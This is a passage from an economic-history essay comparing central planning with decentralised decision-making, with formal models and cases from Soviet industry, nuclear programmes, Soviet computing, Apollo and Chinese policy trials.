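V is the value of the industry, L and H are the low and high entry costs, and q is the chance that a firm is cheap. δ is the share of the value that survives one round of waiting, so it is 0 when the matter is extremely urgent and 1 when waiting costs nothing. G is the expected value, from the second round on, when both firms are expensive. If p is the probability that an expensive firm enters in a given round,

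G = [p(2 − p)(V − H) − p²H] / [1 − δ(1 − p)²]

In the urgent case, an industry is worthless unless it exists after the first round, while in the non-urgent case the country can wait as long as it likes.

| Value to the country | Chance | Firms decide, urgent | Firms decide, not urgent | Planner picks blindly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms cheap | 1/4 | 180 | 180 | 190 |
| One cheap, one expensive | 1/2 | 190 | 190 | 155 |
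| Both firms expensive | 1/4 | 0 | 111 | 120 |
| Average | | 140 | 168 | 155 |

The ignorant planner scores 155 whether or not the matter is urgent, because he never waits. The firms score 140 when it is urgent and 168 when it can wait, so the planner does better only in the urgent case. The two arrangements are equally good when each round of delay destroys about 23 per cent of the value.

Even in urgent cases, the planner can do worse than the firms if private information matters a great deal. Suppose an expensive firm's cost is 130 instead of 80, and a lone entrant earns 150, so that an expensive firm might still consider entering. The planner's average falls to 130 because his mistakes now cost more. The firms' average in the urgent case stays at 140, so decentralisation does better even though the country cannot wait. When each cost is equally likely and urgency is extreme, the planner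 does better only if the gap between the two costs is less than half the value of the industry.

The model's assumptions disadvantage both the planner and the firms. The planner does not know which firm has lower costs, whereas a real ministry would usually know something about this. The firms cannot talk to each other, although two real firms might announce their plans or merge. Bolton and Farrell also find that the coordination problems disappear as the number of firms becomes very large, provided everyone knows how costs are distributed, because each firm can then predict fairly accurately how many others will enter. The case for the planner is therefore strongest when a few large firms could each do the job.

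### What the models leave out

A self-interested leader can apply the same reasoning and reach a result that is bad for the country. Weitzman measures benefits to the whole organisation, but a ruler may mainly value prestige or staying in power. He can also create a threshold by announcing one. If the leadership declares that every laboratory must use domestic chips by December, ninety per cent compliance will embarrass the minister, so the minister's benefit curve is steep around the target. The country may lose very little if the last laboratories switch in March.

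The goal itself may also be a mistake. Weitzman finds that uncertainty about benefits harms both methods equally, unless it is related to costs, so it drops out of his formula. His formula therefore cannot show whether a centre is ordering the wrong thing. In the two-firm example, everybody knows the industry is worth 200. If it is actually worth nothing, the planner spends 45 on average for no benefit. Private firms can misjudge an industry too, but they have a reason to stay out if they do not expect customers to pay.

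False reports are a further problem. Weitzman accepts that producers have a reason to mislead the centre while it is making a plan, but he thinks they can't hide the truth once the plan is under way, as long as the centre can monitor output and costs accurately. That is a large assumption in an autocracy, where a manufacturer with an order for 100 batches of chips might deliver 100 bad ones, and an inspector who wants to please the minister might accept them.

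Veetil (2017), in *Coordination in centralized and decentralized systems*, simulates what happens when reports contain errors. Numbered agents stand in a random line and must get into numerical order. In the centralised version, they all report their numbers to a coordinator, who assigns their places in a single step. In the decentralised version, randomly chosen neighbours compare numbers and swap places if they seem out of order, which takes many steps. The coordinator is faster, but a mistake in a report to the coordinator does more damage than a mistake between neighbours. If agent 3 reports that it is number 5, it takes agent 5's place, and agent 5 has to go somewhere else.

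The errors Veetil considers are random, whereas an official usually misreports in the direction that helps him. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008) study this behaviour among a firm's division managers, who know local conditions and have their own interests. When coordination matters more, the managers communicate better with each other but worse with headquarters, plausibly because a manager who expects headquarters to impose a common policy has more reason to exaggerate how unusual his division is. Alonso and colleagues conclude that decentralisation can be better even when coordination is extremely important. Planners often justify central control by the need for coordination, but that need can also reduce the quality of the information they receive.

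Both models also leave out most of what people learn over time. Weitzman's centre is bound by each decision until it makes the next, and he notes that his comparison would be irrelevant if the centre could adjust continually and producers responded at once. *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating* (Pizer and Prest, 2016) models a government that can revise its policy as it learns. The paper finds that a quantity limit can then give the best possible outcome in every period, provided that firms can save and trade their allowances over time. A fixed price is never better in this version of the model.

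American sulphur dioxide permits show why trading over time helps. When officials began discussing stricter limits in 2004, years before any could take effect, the price of existing permits rose because firms could save them for later, when they would be worth more. From 2006 the environmental agency reconsidered the rules, courts later struck them down, and the permit price eventually fell to zero. Pizer and Prest conclude that prices can again be the better method if revisions mostly reflect political pressure. Orders therefore work better when the centre revises them for good reasons, which requires it to hear and accept that its earlier order was wrong.

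Bolton and Farrell treat the second firm's entry as waste, which is reasonable for a second railway along the same route. It is less reasonable for research, where nobody knows which method will work and a second attempt may succeed after the first fails. A planner who picks one research team saves money but loses the chance to compare results.

### Conditions that democracies can also meet

The gain in speed and coordination therefore sometimes outweighs the loss of local information, as the third premise claims. The case for overriding local information is strongest when falling short would be disastrous or delay would be very expensive. It is also stronger when producers' private information makes little difference to the decision, for example because their costs are similar. The centre must also have chosen a worthwhile goal and be able to check that it received what it ordered. An elected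 government can meet all these conditions, and is most likely to do so in a war.

The usual example is the United States in the Second World War. In the standard account, mobilisation went badly because the War Production Board had too little authority, until it introduced the Controlled Materials Plan, a form of central planning. *The Paradox of Planning* argues that the plan was too limited and came too late to explain the success. On this view, munitions may have arrived slowly at first because factories take time to build, and the market did a good deal of the coordination. The paper compares the mobilisation more closely to the California gold rush of 1849 than to European central planning.

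Alexander Field criticises the planning itself. According to a review on Econlib, he argues in his book on the mobilisation that wartime production substantially reduced American productivity and that the effects lasted for years after the war. One of his examples is landing craft, the boats that carry soldiers and equipment onto a beach. A shortage of them severely hampered Allied operations. Landing craft are much like Weitzman's rescue flights, since an invasion needs a certain number and cannot wait for the market to provide the rest. A government order was probably the right way to get them, but the planners still left the Allies with too few.

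## How states enforced priorities: industrialisation, nuclear weapons and computers

An elected government may order landing craft during a war and go back to buying what it needs afterwards, but the Soviet Union ran most of its economy by order for about sixty years. Its planners never fully matched what factories produced with what other factories needed, so there were always shortages. The leadership got what it most wanted largely by deciding who went short.

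### How the Soviet priority system worked

Ericson (1988), in *Priority, Duality, and Penetration in the Soviet Command Economy*, separates priority in planning from priority in carrying out the plan. Planners could weigh tanks against tractors while drawing up the annual plan. Once the year began, the economy had to meet its tank target by any feasible means, and tractor production got the resources that remained. The Soviet armed forces had first claim on supplies and could commandeer workers, materials and equipment to meet their targets.

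Suppose a country has 100 workers, each of whom makes one unit of goods in a normal year, and its army needs 40 units of weapons. Forty workers make weapons and sixty make civilian goods. In a bad year, breakdowns and late deliveries cut every worker's output by a fifth. Forty workers would then make only 32 units of weapons, so the planners move ten more from the civilian factories to keep the army's supply at 40. The fifty workers who remain make 40 units of civilian goods instead of 60, a fall of a third.

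Ericson's model is a more general version of this. The planner's problem is to

maximise y₁, subject to y₂ ≥ D, x = (I − A)⁻¹y, a·x ≤ L and x ≤ x̄

Here y₁ is the civilian output available for final use, y₂ is military output, and D is the military output the leadership requires. Total production, x, is larger than final output, y, because factories use up steel, coal and machines in making other things, at the rates in table A. The labour needed per unit is a, the labour available is L, and the capacity of the plants is x̄. An adverse shock changes A or a. Because D is fixed, the whole loss of output comes out of y₁. In the example, factories use only labour, and a rises from 1 worker per unit to 1.25.

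The weapons factories in the example need room for fifty workers, although only forty work there in a normal year. Ericson's model likewise predicts more idle capacity and lower productivity in priority sectors. Yet an inspector comparing the two sectors would probably admire the weapons factories, which met their plan in both years while the civilian factories missed theirs by a third. In a companion study for the RAND Corporation, Lee Badgett had found the Soviet military economy distinctly superior. Ericson accepts that the military economy gave the leadership what it wanted, but argues that much of its waste appeared in other sectors' results.

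Ranking the sectors was also hard because they depended on each other. Tanks need bearings, and bearings need steel. Hildebrandt and Staugaard (1991), in *The Changing Soviet Priority Economy*, modelled the conflict between the leaders' ranking and the one imposed by these dependencies. In their model, a shock in any sector generally left resources idle in the low-priority sector. Workers in a tractor plant, for example, have little to do if the bearings have gone to the army. Total final output was never higher than if planners had weighed each trade-off.

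First claim on supplies does not guarantee good weapons, because producers given orders and resources may be tempted to shirk or steal. *The Fundamental Problem of Command* (Harrison 2003) treats this temptation as the basic difficulty of running an economy by command. The Soviet armed forces therefore stationed their own representatives, the *voenpredy*, inside factories, where they could refuse bad output. Because they worked for the customer, they had less reason than a factory's director to pass a faulty tank, although some came to terms with the managers they were supposed to watch. Civilian customers could rarely refuse anything, since they might wait months for a replacement. Civilian campaigns usually had no equivalent of the *voenpredy*, and the drive to develop gas in western Siberia had high priority but nobody in overall command.

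### Why failing projects survived

Shortages came from the way states funded firms, as well as from bad luck. The Hungarian economist János Kornai observed that socialist firms that lost money never closed, because the state covered their losses, and he called this a soft budget constraint. In Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021), the economist Gérard Roland explains that such firms hardly respond to prices. They ask for more steel and workers whether or not they can use them profitably, and when every firm does this, shortages spread through the whole economy.

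A ministry could promise not to rescue any project, but it would find the promise hard to keep. Suppose it puts 100 million roubles into a factory that should return 150 million. When the money runs out, it learns that the factory needs another 60 million and will return only 80 million. The project was not worth starting, since it costs 160 million in total and returns half that. But the first 100 million is already spent, and finishing the factory will bring in 20 million more than the remaining cost, so the ministry pays. A director who foresees this has little reason to mention the extra 60 million when he applies, so the soft budget constraint also gives people a reason to hide local information.

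Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin built a model along these lines, in which many small lenders are better than one large lender at refusing the second payment but also turn away some good projects that are slow to pay off. Maskin notes that centrally planned economies have been particularly prone to soft budgets, but that capitalist economies have them too, as the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s showed. Kornai, Maskin and Roland (2004), in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint*, conclude that the problem can arise in any economic system.

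A soft budget can be useful to a leadership with a priority. A bomb programme that runs out of money gets more, as it should if the country needs a bomb. But a project that will never work also gets more money, so the leadership needs some other way to tell the two apart.

### What Stalin's industrialisation gained and cost

From 1928 Stalin forced the peasants onto collective farms, took their grain and poured resources into heavy industry. *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2013) tries to estimate how the economy would have developed without him. It reports that between 1928 and 1940 pig iron production rose 4.5-fold, electricity ninefold and machine tool output twentyfold. The share of the labour force in farming fell from 74 to 54 per cent, and output per head rose by 80 per cent.

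Cheremukhin and colleagues compared Stalin's economy with tsarist Russia's from 1885 to 1913, using a model with two sectors, farming and industry. If a worker would produce twice as much value in a factory as on a farm but stays on the farm, something must be keeping him there. The model represents such barriers as "wedges", which work like taxes on moving labour or capital to a better use. They found that, relative to tsarist times, most wedges rose substantially in 1928–35 and then fell in 1936–40. Productivity generally remained below its pre-First World War trend, so the growth seems to have come mainly from moving people and capital into industry.

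They estimate that Stalin's policies caused a loss equivalent to 24 per cent of consumption in 1928–40 and a gain of 16 per cent after 1941. Blattman (2013), in *Was Stalin necessary for Russian industrialization*, quotes a lifetime gain of 16.5 per cent for the generation born in 1940. Somebody born in 1928 lost about 1 per cent over a lifetime, presumably because the model weights earlier consumption more heavily. These figures exclude the harm done by political repression, and averages over consumers' lifetimes reflect little of what happened to the millions who starved in 1932–33.

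The later gain depends on what would have happened after 1940, so the economists also tried other growth scenarios and compared the Soviet Union with Japan and with the New Economic Policy, the partly market system that Stalin abolished. They answer the question in their title with a firm no.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* defends more of the record, arguing that planning largely made up for its own inefficiency by breaking the power of tsarist industrial monopolies, and that the steel complex at Magnitogorsk, far from the western border, was invaluable in the Second World War. The point about the war is serious, because a measure of consumption gives no special weight to avoiding defeat. But it justifies Stalin's methods only if a less brutal government could not have built enough heavy industry in time. Magnitogorsk is evidence that the Soviet state could build heavy industry, but much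 weaker evidence that doing so required famine.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

Soviet spies had followed the American bomb project for years before the bombing of Hiroshima proved that it had worked. Two weeks later, in August 1945, Stalin set up a special committee under Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, to build a Soviet bomb. The physicist Igor Kurchatov directed the science. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

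The first Soviet atomic bomb was close to a copy of the American plutonium bomb, which Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had described in detail to Soviet intelligence. Soviet physicists had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, which they tested in 1951, but Beria and Kurchatov wanted one they knew would explode. The stolen description saved the physicists from some dead ends, but they still had to find uranium ore, build a reactor and learn to separate the plutonium. Beria suspected that the intelligence might be a trap, so Soviet scientists repeated many of the measurements.

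Stalin told Kurchatov in January 1946 not to economise, although much of the country lay in ruins. A famine that began later that year killed at least a million people. Prisoners dug uranium and built the secret towns. At the plutonium plant near Chelyabinsk, the first reactor began to fail within months of starting. Replacing its fuel would have caused a long delay, so workers removed the radioactive fuel slugs, sorted them and put the usable ones back. Many received dangerous doses. The plant also poured radioactive waste into the Techa, a river that supplied villages downstream. The plant's managers knew a good deal about these dangers but carried on because the deadline mattered more to them.

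Technical advice was better received, though not always welcome. Pyotr Kapitsa, one of the country's most famous physicists, wrote to Stalin in 1945 that Beria was like a conductor who waved the baton but could not read the score. He also thought the Soviet Union should look for its own, cheaper route to the bomb. Stalin let him leave the project and later took away his institute, but did not imprison him. Rejecting Kapitsa's proposal was probably reasonable if speed mattered most, since nobody knew whether a cheaper route existed.

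Physicists also escaped the fate of Soviet geneticists. In August 1948 Stalin backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and Lysenko's followers drove many of his opponents out of their jobs. Party philosophers were preparing a conference for early 1949 to attack parts of relativity and quantum mechanics as "idealist", but the authorities cancelled it. Physicists later told a story in which Kurchatov warned Beria that the bomb depended on both theories, and Stalin agreed to leave the physicists in peace because he could always shoot them afterwards. Historians disagree about whether that conversation explains the cancellation, but Stalin did let ideology wreck genetics while largely sparing nuclear physics. Lysenko always found an explanation for a failed harvest, but physicists could not have explained away a bomb that did not explode.

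### China's bombs, missiles and satellite

Mao Zedong decided to build nuclear weapons in January 1955. The Soviet Union agreed to help, then backed out in 1959 and withdrew its advisers the following year. China nevertheless tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967. In between, it fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead across its own territory. It put its first satellite into orbit in April 1970. Chinese officials still cite the programme as a triumph of the whole-nation system, their term for concentrating national resources on one major project.

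The most expensive years of China's bomb programme overlapped with the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward. In the summer of 1961, leaders argued about whether the country could afford to continue, and some wanted to spend the money on recovery instead. Chen Yi, the foreign minister, replied that China should build the bomb even if people had to pawn their trousers. His side won, and the leadership continued the programme knowing what it cost.

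They had a team under General Zhang Aiping check the technical prospects. The team visited the laboratories and factories that autumn and reported that a test in 1964 was feasible if the centre removed certain bottlenecks. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the programme, pushed through rules that reserved five-sixths of researchers' working time for research, after years of losing time to political meetings. When his scientists went hungry, he asked army commands to send them soybeans and meat.

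Most Chinese scientists had no such patron. Mao's campaigns repeatedly put ideology above science (Bequelin, 2026, *Shooting the Suns*), and from 1966 to 1976 the Cultural Revolution closed schools and universities across the country. Zhou Enlai, the premier, ordered protection for leading weapons scientists, but it didn't always work. In 1968 a mob beat Yao Tongbin, an expert on missile materials, to death, and Zhao Jiuzhang, who had led early work on the satellite, killed himself. The programme kept going partly because central leaders protected it from political campaigns that the leadership itself had launched.

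### Copying IBM

The Soviet Union also had excellent computer designers and a government that wanted computers. The BESM-6, which Sergei Lebedev's team designed in the 1960s, came close to the best Western machines. But factories produced only about 350 over the next twenty years. In January 1970 the country had about 5,500 working computers, compared with 62,500 in the United States. Many Soviet models were incompatible, so a program written for one would not run on another.

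IBM had dealt with that problem in 1964 with the System/360, a family of large and small computers that could run the same programs. The Soviet Union decided to build a compatible family of its own, called Ryad, but sources disagree about when. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review*, reports that a senior official of the Academy of Sciences leaked the decision around 1964. Levin, in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*, dates the Soviet government's directive to December 1967. The official history begins with an agreement between the Soviet Union and five allies in December 1969.

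The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* explains that the planners hoped to save time and money by copying IBM's System/360, which would also let them use software that already existed for IBM's machines. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum adds that System/360 used eight-bit bytes, which Soviet computers did not, and that without them the new machines could not easily exchange information with the IBM computers that dominated elsewhere. Lebedev's institute, which led the project at first, listed points in System/360's favour in a 1966 report, although historians usually count Lebedev himself among the opponents of copying.

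The CIA judged that Ryad was at least three years behind schedule at the time of its assessment. IBM meanwhile brought out the System/370, the successor to the System/360, in 1970. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), published in the American journal *Computing Surveys*, calls Ryad "effectively a reverse engineering" of the System/360. It describes the machines as backward by Western and Japanese standards but of considerable technological and economic importance. *Time* reported that they were the most advanced computers in general Soviet use and that the lag was greatest in speed. In 1975 the state airline, Aeroflot, bought two American computers, for about $5 million each, to handle its international reservations.

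Copying probably explains less of the Soviet lag in computing than some critics think. They argue that it pushed aside original designs, but the country could not produce many of the BESM-6, which was an original design, either. Copying could not make up for weak factories while IBM kept improving its machines. A computer based on a 1964 design was out of date by the time most users received it, whereas a bomb based on a 1945 design was still as destructive in 1949.

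### The network that ministries did not want

Other Soviet scientists wanted to connect computers into a national network that would help run the planned economy. In January 1959 Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer, proposed one to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, and a government commission supported the idea. Later that year Kitov suggested that civilian planners could share the army's computers, and criticised the Defence Ministry's use of them. The army dismissed him and the party expelled him. The armed forces had the best machines because the state gave the military priority, and they did not want to share them.

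Gerovitch (2008), in *InterNyet*, describes how later proposals circulated through many party and government agencies that kept revising them. In 1962, American officials were alarmed by what Soviet cybernetics, the science of control and communication, might achieve, an early case of rivals mistaking plans for achievements. The most ambitious plan, OGAS, came from the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov. CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet* explains that OGAS would have kept the state plan but used computer models to make decisions faster and more accurate. Later analyses found that the state network of computer centres meant to support OGAS would need 200 regional centres, 2,500 belonging to branches of industry and 22,000 others.

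Glushkov presented OGAS to the Politburo on 1 October 1970. According to *How Not to Network a Nation* (Yee, 2017), a review of Benjamin Peters's history of the project, the general secretary and the prime minister were absent, and the meeting neither fully approved nor rejected the plan. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed it because he thought it would strengthen the Central Statistical Administration at his ministry's expense. The Soviet Union never built the national network, although the CIA's *Enterprise-Level Computing in the Soviet Economy* (1987) says that the 1971 party congress approved the OGAS concept. Other accounts say that the congress endorsed only local systems.

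Peters argues in *How Not to Network a Nation* that the American and Soviet computer networks reversed the usual Cold War contrast. ARPANET, the American forerunner of the internet, grew out of well-managed government subsidies and cooperation between researchers, while Soviet agencies competed for control of the network and blocked one another. The Soviet state could reroute half the country's steel, but it did not get two ministries to share data, mainly because its leaders never forced them to.

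Local systems did spread, but slowly. The CIA reports that the Soviet Union expected to spend 24.5 billion roubles on computing between 1966 and 1985. By then fewer than 10 per cent of enterprises had a computerised management system, and most used it only for accounting. The equipment was slow and unreliable, and installing it could disrupt production enough to make a factory miss its plan. Computers also threatened managers' control over what their superiors knew. A system that reported stocks directly to the ministry could expose spare steel that a director had kept off the books.

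Computers that controlled industrial processes did better. In 1981–85 enterprises installed about 520 of them a year, compared with 180 management systems. They may have been more useful or easier to install, but a computer that regulates the temperature of a furnace also gives a manager less to fear. Spending on management systems fits the soft budget constraint well, since it rose in every five-year plan although the systems had changed very little about how managers worked.

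### What the leaders overrode and what they protected

| | Soviet bomb, 1945–49 | Chinese bomb, missile and satellite programme, 1955–70 | Soviet computing, 1960s–80s |
|---|---|---|---|
| How exact was the goal? | Very: a nuclear explosion | Very: explosions, a missile flight and a satellite in orbit | Fairly exact for Ryad, vague for OGAS |
| Had others shown it was possible? | Yes, and spies supplied a design | Yes, and Soviet advisers helped until 1960 | Yes for Ryad, no for OGAS |
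| How did failure become visible? | In a test | In tests and launches | Slowly, through delays and poor use |
| How much freedom did the experts have? | Considerable on physics, under police surveillance | Considerable on technical matters, much less after 1966 | IBM's design constrained Ryad's engineers; ministries blocked the network's designers |
| Who paid? | Prisoners, plant workers, villagers downstream and consumers | The civilian economy, including a hungry countryside | The state budget, and users who waited for better machines |

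The leaders of the nuclear programmes went to considerable trouble to learn whether the physics was right, and they protected people who could tell them. They overrode objections about cost, but they did so like the minister who believes his engineers about the slow chip and gives the order anyway. The human toll should therefore not be taken to show that the programmes succeeded because their leaders ignored information. OGAS hardly fits that claim either, because the Soviet leadership gave way to the ministries and managers who opposed the network.

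Fear probably made people work harder for Beria. It distorted reports less than it later did in the Great Leap Forward, because a test would soon have exposed a scientist who falsely claimed that the bomb was ready, whereas an official who exaggerated a harvest or the benefits of an accounting system could hope that nobody would ever find out.

Expert freedom and a clear test did not guarantee success. The Soviet attempt to put a man on the Moon had a goal as exact as the bomb's, and its failures were just as visible. But the leadership did not firmly commit to it until 1964, three years after President Kennedy, and rival design bureaux continued to compete for money and political backing. The engineers never tested the complete first stage of the N1 rocket on the ground before flying it, and all four launches, between 1969 and 1972, failed. Lists of famous state campaigns tend to omit such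 cases, especially when the state kept them secret for two decades, so the bomb may make this method seem more reliable than it is.

### Democracies run such campaigns too

The United States built the first atomic bombs through the Manhattan Project of 1942–45, which cost about $2 billion. Most members of Congress approved the money without knowing what it was for. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, secured the highest priority for scarce materials and borrowed more than 14,000 tons of silver from the Treasury because copper was needed elsewhere. Families at the sites chosen for the plants had only weeks to leave their farms. The project is a good example of Ericson's observation that all economies use priority mechanisms for their armed forces and in emergencies.

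The Manhattan Project was a harder technical task than the Soviet one, since nobody had yet shown that a bomb was possible. Groves therefore paid for several ways of enriching uranium at once, as well as for plutonium. A planner who wanted to avoid duplication would have picked one method and might have picked badly. Bad technical news also reached the project's leaders quickly. In 1944 measurements at Los Alamos showed that the gun-type plutonium bomb would not work, because reactor-produced plutonium would set off the chain reaction too early. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, abandoned the design that summer and reorganised much of the laboratory around a different one.

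Apollo shows that a democracy can do something similar in peacetime and in public. Kennedy set the goal in May 1961, two American astronauts walked on the Moon in July 1969, and the programme cost about $25 billion. In November 1961 a NASA engineer, John Houbolt, bypassed his superiors to argue for sending a small landing craft down from lunar orbit instead of landing a whole large spacecraft. NASA adopted the plan the next year. Kapitsa lost his laboratory after writing to the Soviet leadership, but Houbolt suffered no such penalty. Congress began to cut NASA's budget well before the landing, which suggests that elected representatives will pay heavily for such a goal but may not do so for long.

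Elected governments can also choose a goal they don't know how to reach. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that would reason using formal logic and many processors working at once. Some promoters also spoke of machines that would understand speech and translate languages. The government spent roughly 50 billion yen, about $400 million. Computer companies lent researchers but were reluctant to contribute their own money, which was local information about the project's prospects.

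The researchers built working parallel machines, but few customers had reason to want them because cheaper general-purpose computers improved so quickly. Nobody had shown that logic programming was the right route to machine intelligence, and no single test could have settled it. In these respects the project resembled OGAS more than the bomb, although Japan had free elections and a free press. The main difference from OGAS was that the ministry wound the project up after a modest extension and offered its software to anyone who wanted it, while Soviet planners were still raising their budget for management computers after nearly twenty years.

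## How China's central and local governments divide decisions

Each of the Soviet ministries that stalled the national computer network ran one branch of the economy for the whole country. China copied much of Soviet planning in the 1950s but left far more of its economy to the provinces, and this difference remained after the planning ended. A 2007 estimate quoted in *Institutions and China's comparative development* (2020) puts the share of public spending by provinces and the governments below them at about 74 per cent. Luo, Wang and Yang count 31 provincial-level units, 333 prefectures, 2,853 counties and more than 40,000 townships in *Laboratories of Autocracy* (2025). Officials in these governments still depend on their superiors because the Communist Party's Organization Department manages careers at every level.

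### Provinces instead of ministries

*Coordination and Experimentation in M-Form and U-Form Organizations* (Qian, Roland and Xu, 2005) compares the Soviet economy to Ford in the 1920s and the Chinese economy to General Motors in the 1930s. Ford had a manufacturing department and a sales department that each served the whole firm, much as the Soviet Union had separate ministries for steel, machinery and other industries. General Motors had divisions, such as Chevrolet and Oldsmobile, that each made and sold their own cars, much as each Chinese province had its own steelworks, machine shops and farms. The Soviet planning office handled about 12 million planning indicators, while its Chinese counterpart never handled more than 1,000.

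Suppose a truck's engine and body must both change to fit a better gearbox. In a Chinese province, one official oversees the plants that make them and can sort out the mismatch himself. In the Soviet system, each ministry reports to the centre, which has to work out from the reports how the parts should fit. If each report is right with probability λ and m ministries are involved, the centre has accurate information from all of them with probability λᵐ. For five ministries whose reports are each 90 per cent reliable, that is 59 per cent. In this model, reports are wrong because of honest miscommunication, such as between engineers and accountants.

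Because provinces are self-contained, one can also test a reform before the others adopt it. Suppose ten provinces are considering a reform with a one-in-five chance of working. If it works, it adds 10 million yuan a year to each province's output. If it fails, each province that adopted it loses 10 million and drops it after a year. If all ten adopt it at once, their combined loss in the first year averages 60 million. If one province goes first, the average loss is 6 million, and the other nine can follow a year later if the reform works.

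Qian and colleagues show that a trial is the better choice whenever the chance of success is below

p* = (R + C) / (2R + δC)

R, here 100 million yuan, is the yearly gain from a working reform that covers the whole country. C is the cost of setting the reform up everywhere, and δ is the value today of a yuan received next year. If C is zero, p* is 50 per cent. If C is 50 million yuan and δ is 0.9, p* rises to about 61 per cent, because a trial also saves most of the set-up cost when the reform fails.

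A country run by ministries gains little from such trials. The engine ministry would have to make new engines for one region and old ones for the rest, while the centre coordinated both. In the model, such a country does better to change everything at once or nothing.

Ministries have an advantage when a project is likely to work, because they specialise and pay the set-up cost only once. Qian and colleagues offer steel as evidence. Soviet output rose from 14.5 million tons in 1947 to 102 million in 1967, while Chinese output rose from 13.3 million tons in 1969 to only 61.6 million in 1989. The comparison is suggestive at best, because China spent several of those years in the Cultural Revolution and later produced more than a billion tons a year without creating Soviet-style ministries.

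The model assumes that everybody wants what is best for the country, so it does not explain why a provincial leader would experiment. Maskin, Qian and Xu offer a reason in *Incentives, Information, and Organizational Form*. When provinces are similar, their leaders are easier to judge. If exports slump and one coastal province grows by 9 per cent while its neighbour grows by 6, the slump cannot explain the difference, and the centre learns something about the two leaders. The heads of a steel ministry and a textile ministry are much harder to compare, because bad luck in steel may not affect textiles.

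Such comparisons make it easier for Beijing to reward results and leave the methods to the provinces. The system is supposed to work this way, but it may work differently in practice.

### What policy trials teach the centre

China turned local experiments into a formal procedure. A central ministry publishes guidelines for a new policy and either picks a few places to try it or asks for volunteers. Each place writes its own plan. If the results look good, the ministry extends the trial to more places and may eventually make the policy national. Trials with poor results usually stop spreading, and few ministries announce that they failed.

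*Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) covers 633 policy trials that 98 central ministries and commissions began between 1980 and 2020. Of the completed trials, 46.1 per cent never led to a national policy. Since the centre had thought all of these policies promising enough to test, this suggests that it can respond to unfavourable results.

The trial sites were not typical, however. In 80.7 per cent of trials they were richer on average than the places left out, although the National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning agency, says that trial sites should be fairly representative of the country. Carbon trading, for example, began in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and four other relatively prosperous places.

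Officials' ambition and connections explain part of the bias towards richer places. Officials who took part in a successful trial were 22.3 per cent more likely to be promoted, so ambitious officials sought trials out. When someone who had worked in a province became a minister, their ministry assigned that province 28.8 per cent more trials. Wang and Yang estimate that incentives of this kind account for almost half of the bias.

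Officials then worked unusually hard to make their trials succeed. Local governments spent about 5 per cent more on the policy area being tested, especially where the leader had good prospects of promotion. Spending did not rise in the same way when the policy went national. A farming policy may therefore have looked good partly because an ambitious county leader spent extra money on farming that year.

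The centre seems not to have fully allowed for this. Wang and Yang looked at counties that received unexpected income from land during a trial, for reasons unrelated to the policy. A doubling of land revenue made the policy 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. The policy was also more likely to go national if a more ambitious leader happened to take over a trial site. When policies spread beyond the trial sites, their effect on local growth was on average 74 per cent smaller. These numbers come from the 2021 working paper, but Wang and Yang report the same three problems in the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025: unrepresentative sites, extra effort and a centre that does not fully correct for either.

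One reply is that the centre may want strong sites. *Fixed Effects as Generated Regressors* (2026) points out that the centre often sets a policy's aim and leaves the details to the trial sites. A capable city may, for example, work out a good way to run an insurance scheme, which weaker cities can then use. This is reasonable, but it should apply most to complicated policies, and Wang and Yang found slightly less bias towards rich places in trials involving several ministries than in trials involving one.

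A reform of county finances shows why it helps to test a policy in a wider range of places. The reform let provinces deal directly with counties instead of going through the prefectures. The first counties to try it were much richer than the others, and they gained. Later rounds added poorer counties, which did worse after the reform. If the trials had stopped after the early rounds, the central government would probably have drawn the wrong conclusion. Wang and Yang calculate that a nationwide version would have had no net effect, because gains in some counties would have offset losses in others. The central government did not extend the reform to the whole country.

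Wang and Yang do not compare trials with having no trials, so their findings are not evidence that trials are worse. A policy that works a quarter as well as hoped is still better than a national disaster like the Great Leap Forward, which had no trial stage that could have stopped it.

### When everybody follows the same list

The arrangement depends on provinces choosing different industries, or at least choosing for themselves. But once their superiors publish a list of favoured industries, officials may find it safer to choose from it.

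*Decoding China's Industrial Policies* (Fang, Li and Lu, 2025) used language models to sort through 3 million government documents from 2000 to 2022 and identified about 770,000 as industrial policy. The central government issued only 13 per cent of these, according to SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, while provinces issued 45 per cent and cities 39 per cent. These shares could overstate how decentralised China is, because the central government may have chosen the subjects of documents that provinces and cities wrote.

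To see which level of government chose the industries, the economists recorded which ones each city targeted each year and compared them with the lists of its province and of Beijing. Cities tended to follow both, but followed their own province more closely. Poorer cities followed more closely than rich ones, as did cities in provinces with many other cities, where officials face more competition for promotion. Leaders with personal ties to their superiors, such as a shared home town or college, followed less closely, perhaps because they risked less by doing so.

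Local strengths, as well as copying, influence which industries cities back. Fang and colleagues also found that cities were more likely to back industries in which they were already relatively strong or which were already large locally. Richer cities paid more attention to relative strength, while poorer ones tended to back industries that were already large, which may mean that established firms had captured the local government. Local officials also had considerable freedom to choose their methods. Rich cities were usually the first to use new policy tools, and other governments, including higher ones, adopted them later.

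Cities that followed the pioneers into an industry attracted smaller and less productive firms, and their firms in that industry had lower revenues and profits. These cities also adapted their policies less to local conditions. Fang and colleagues call their findings descriptive, and followers may have had worse prospects to begin with, so copying may not have caused all of the difference.

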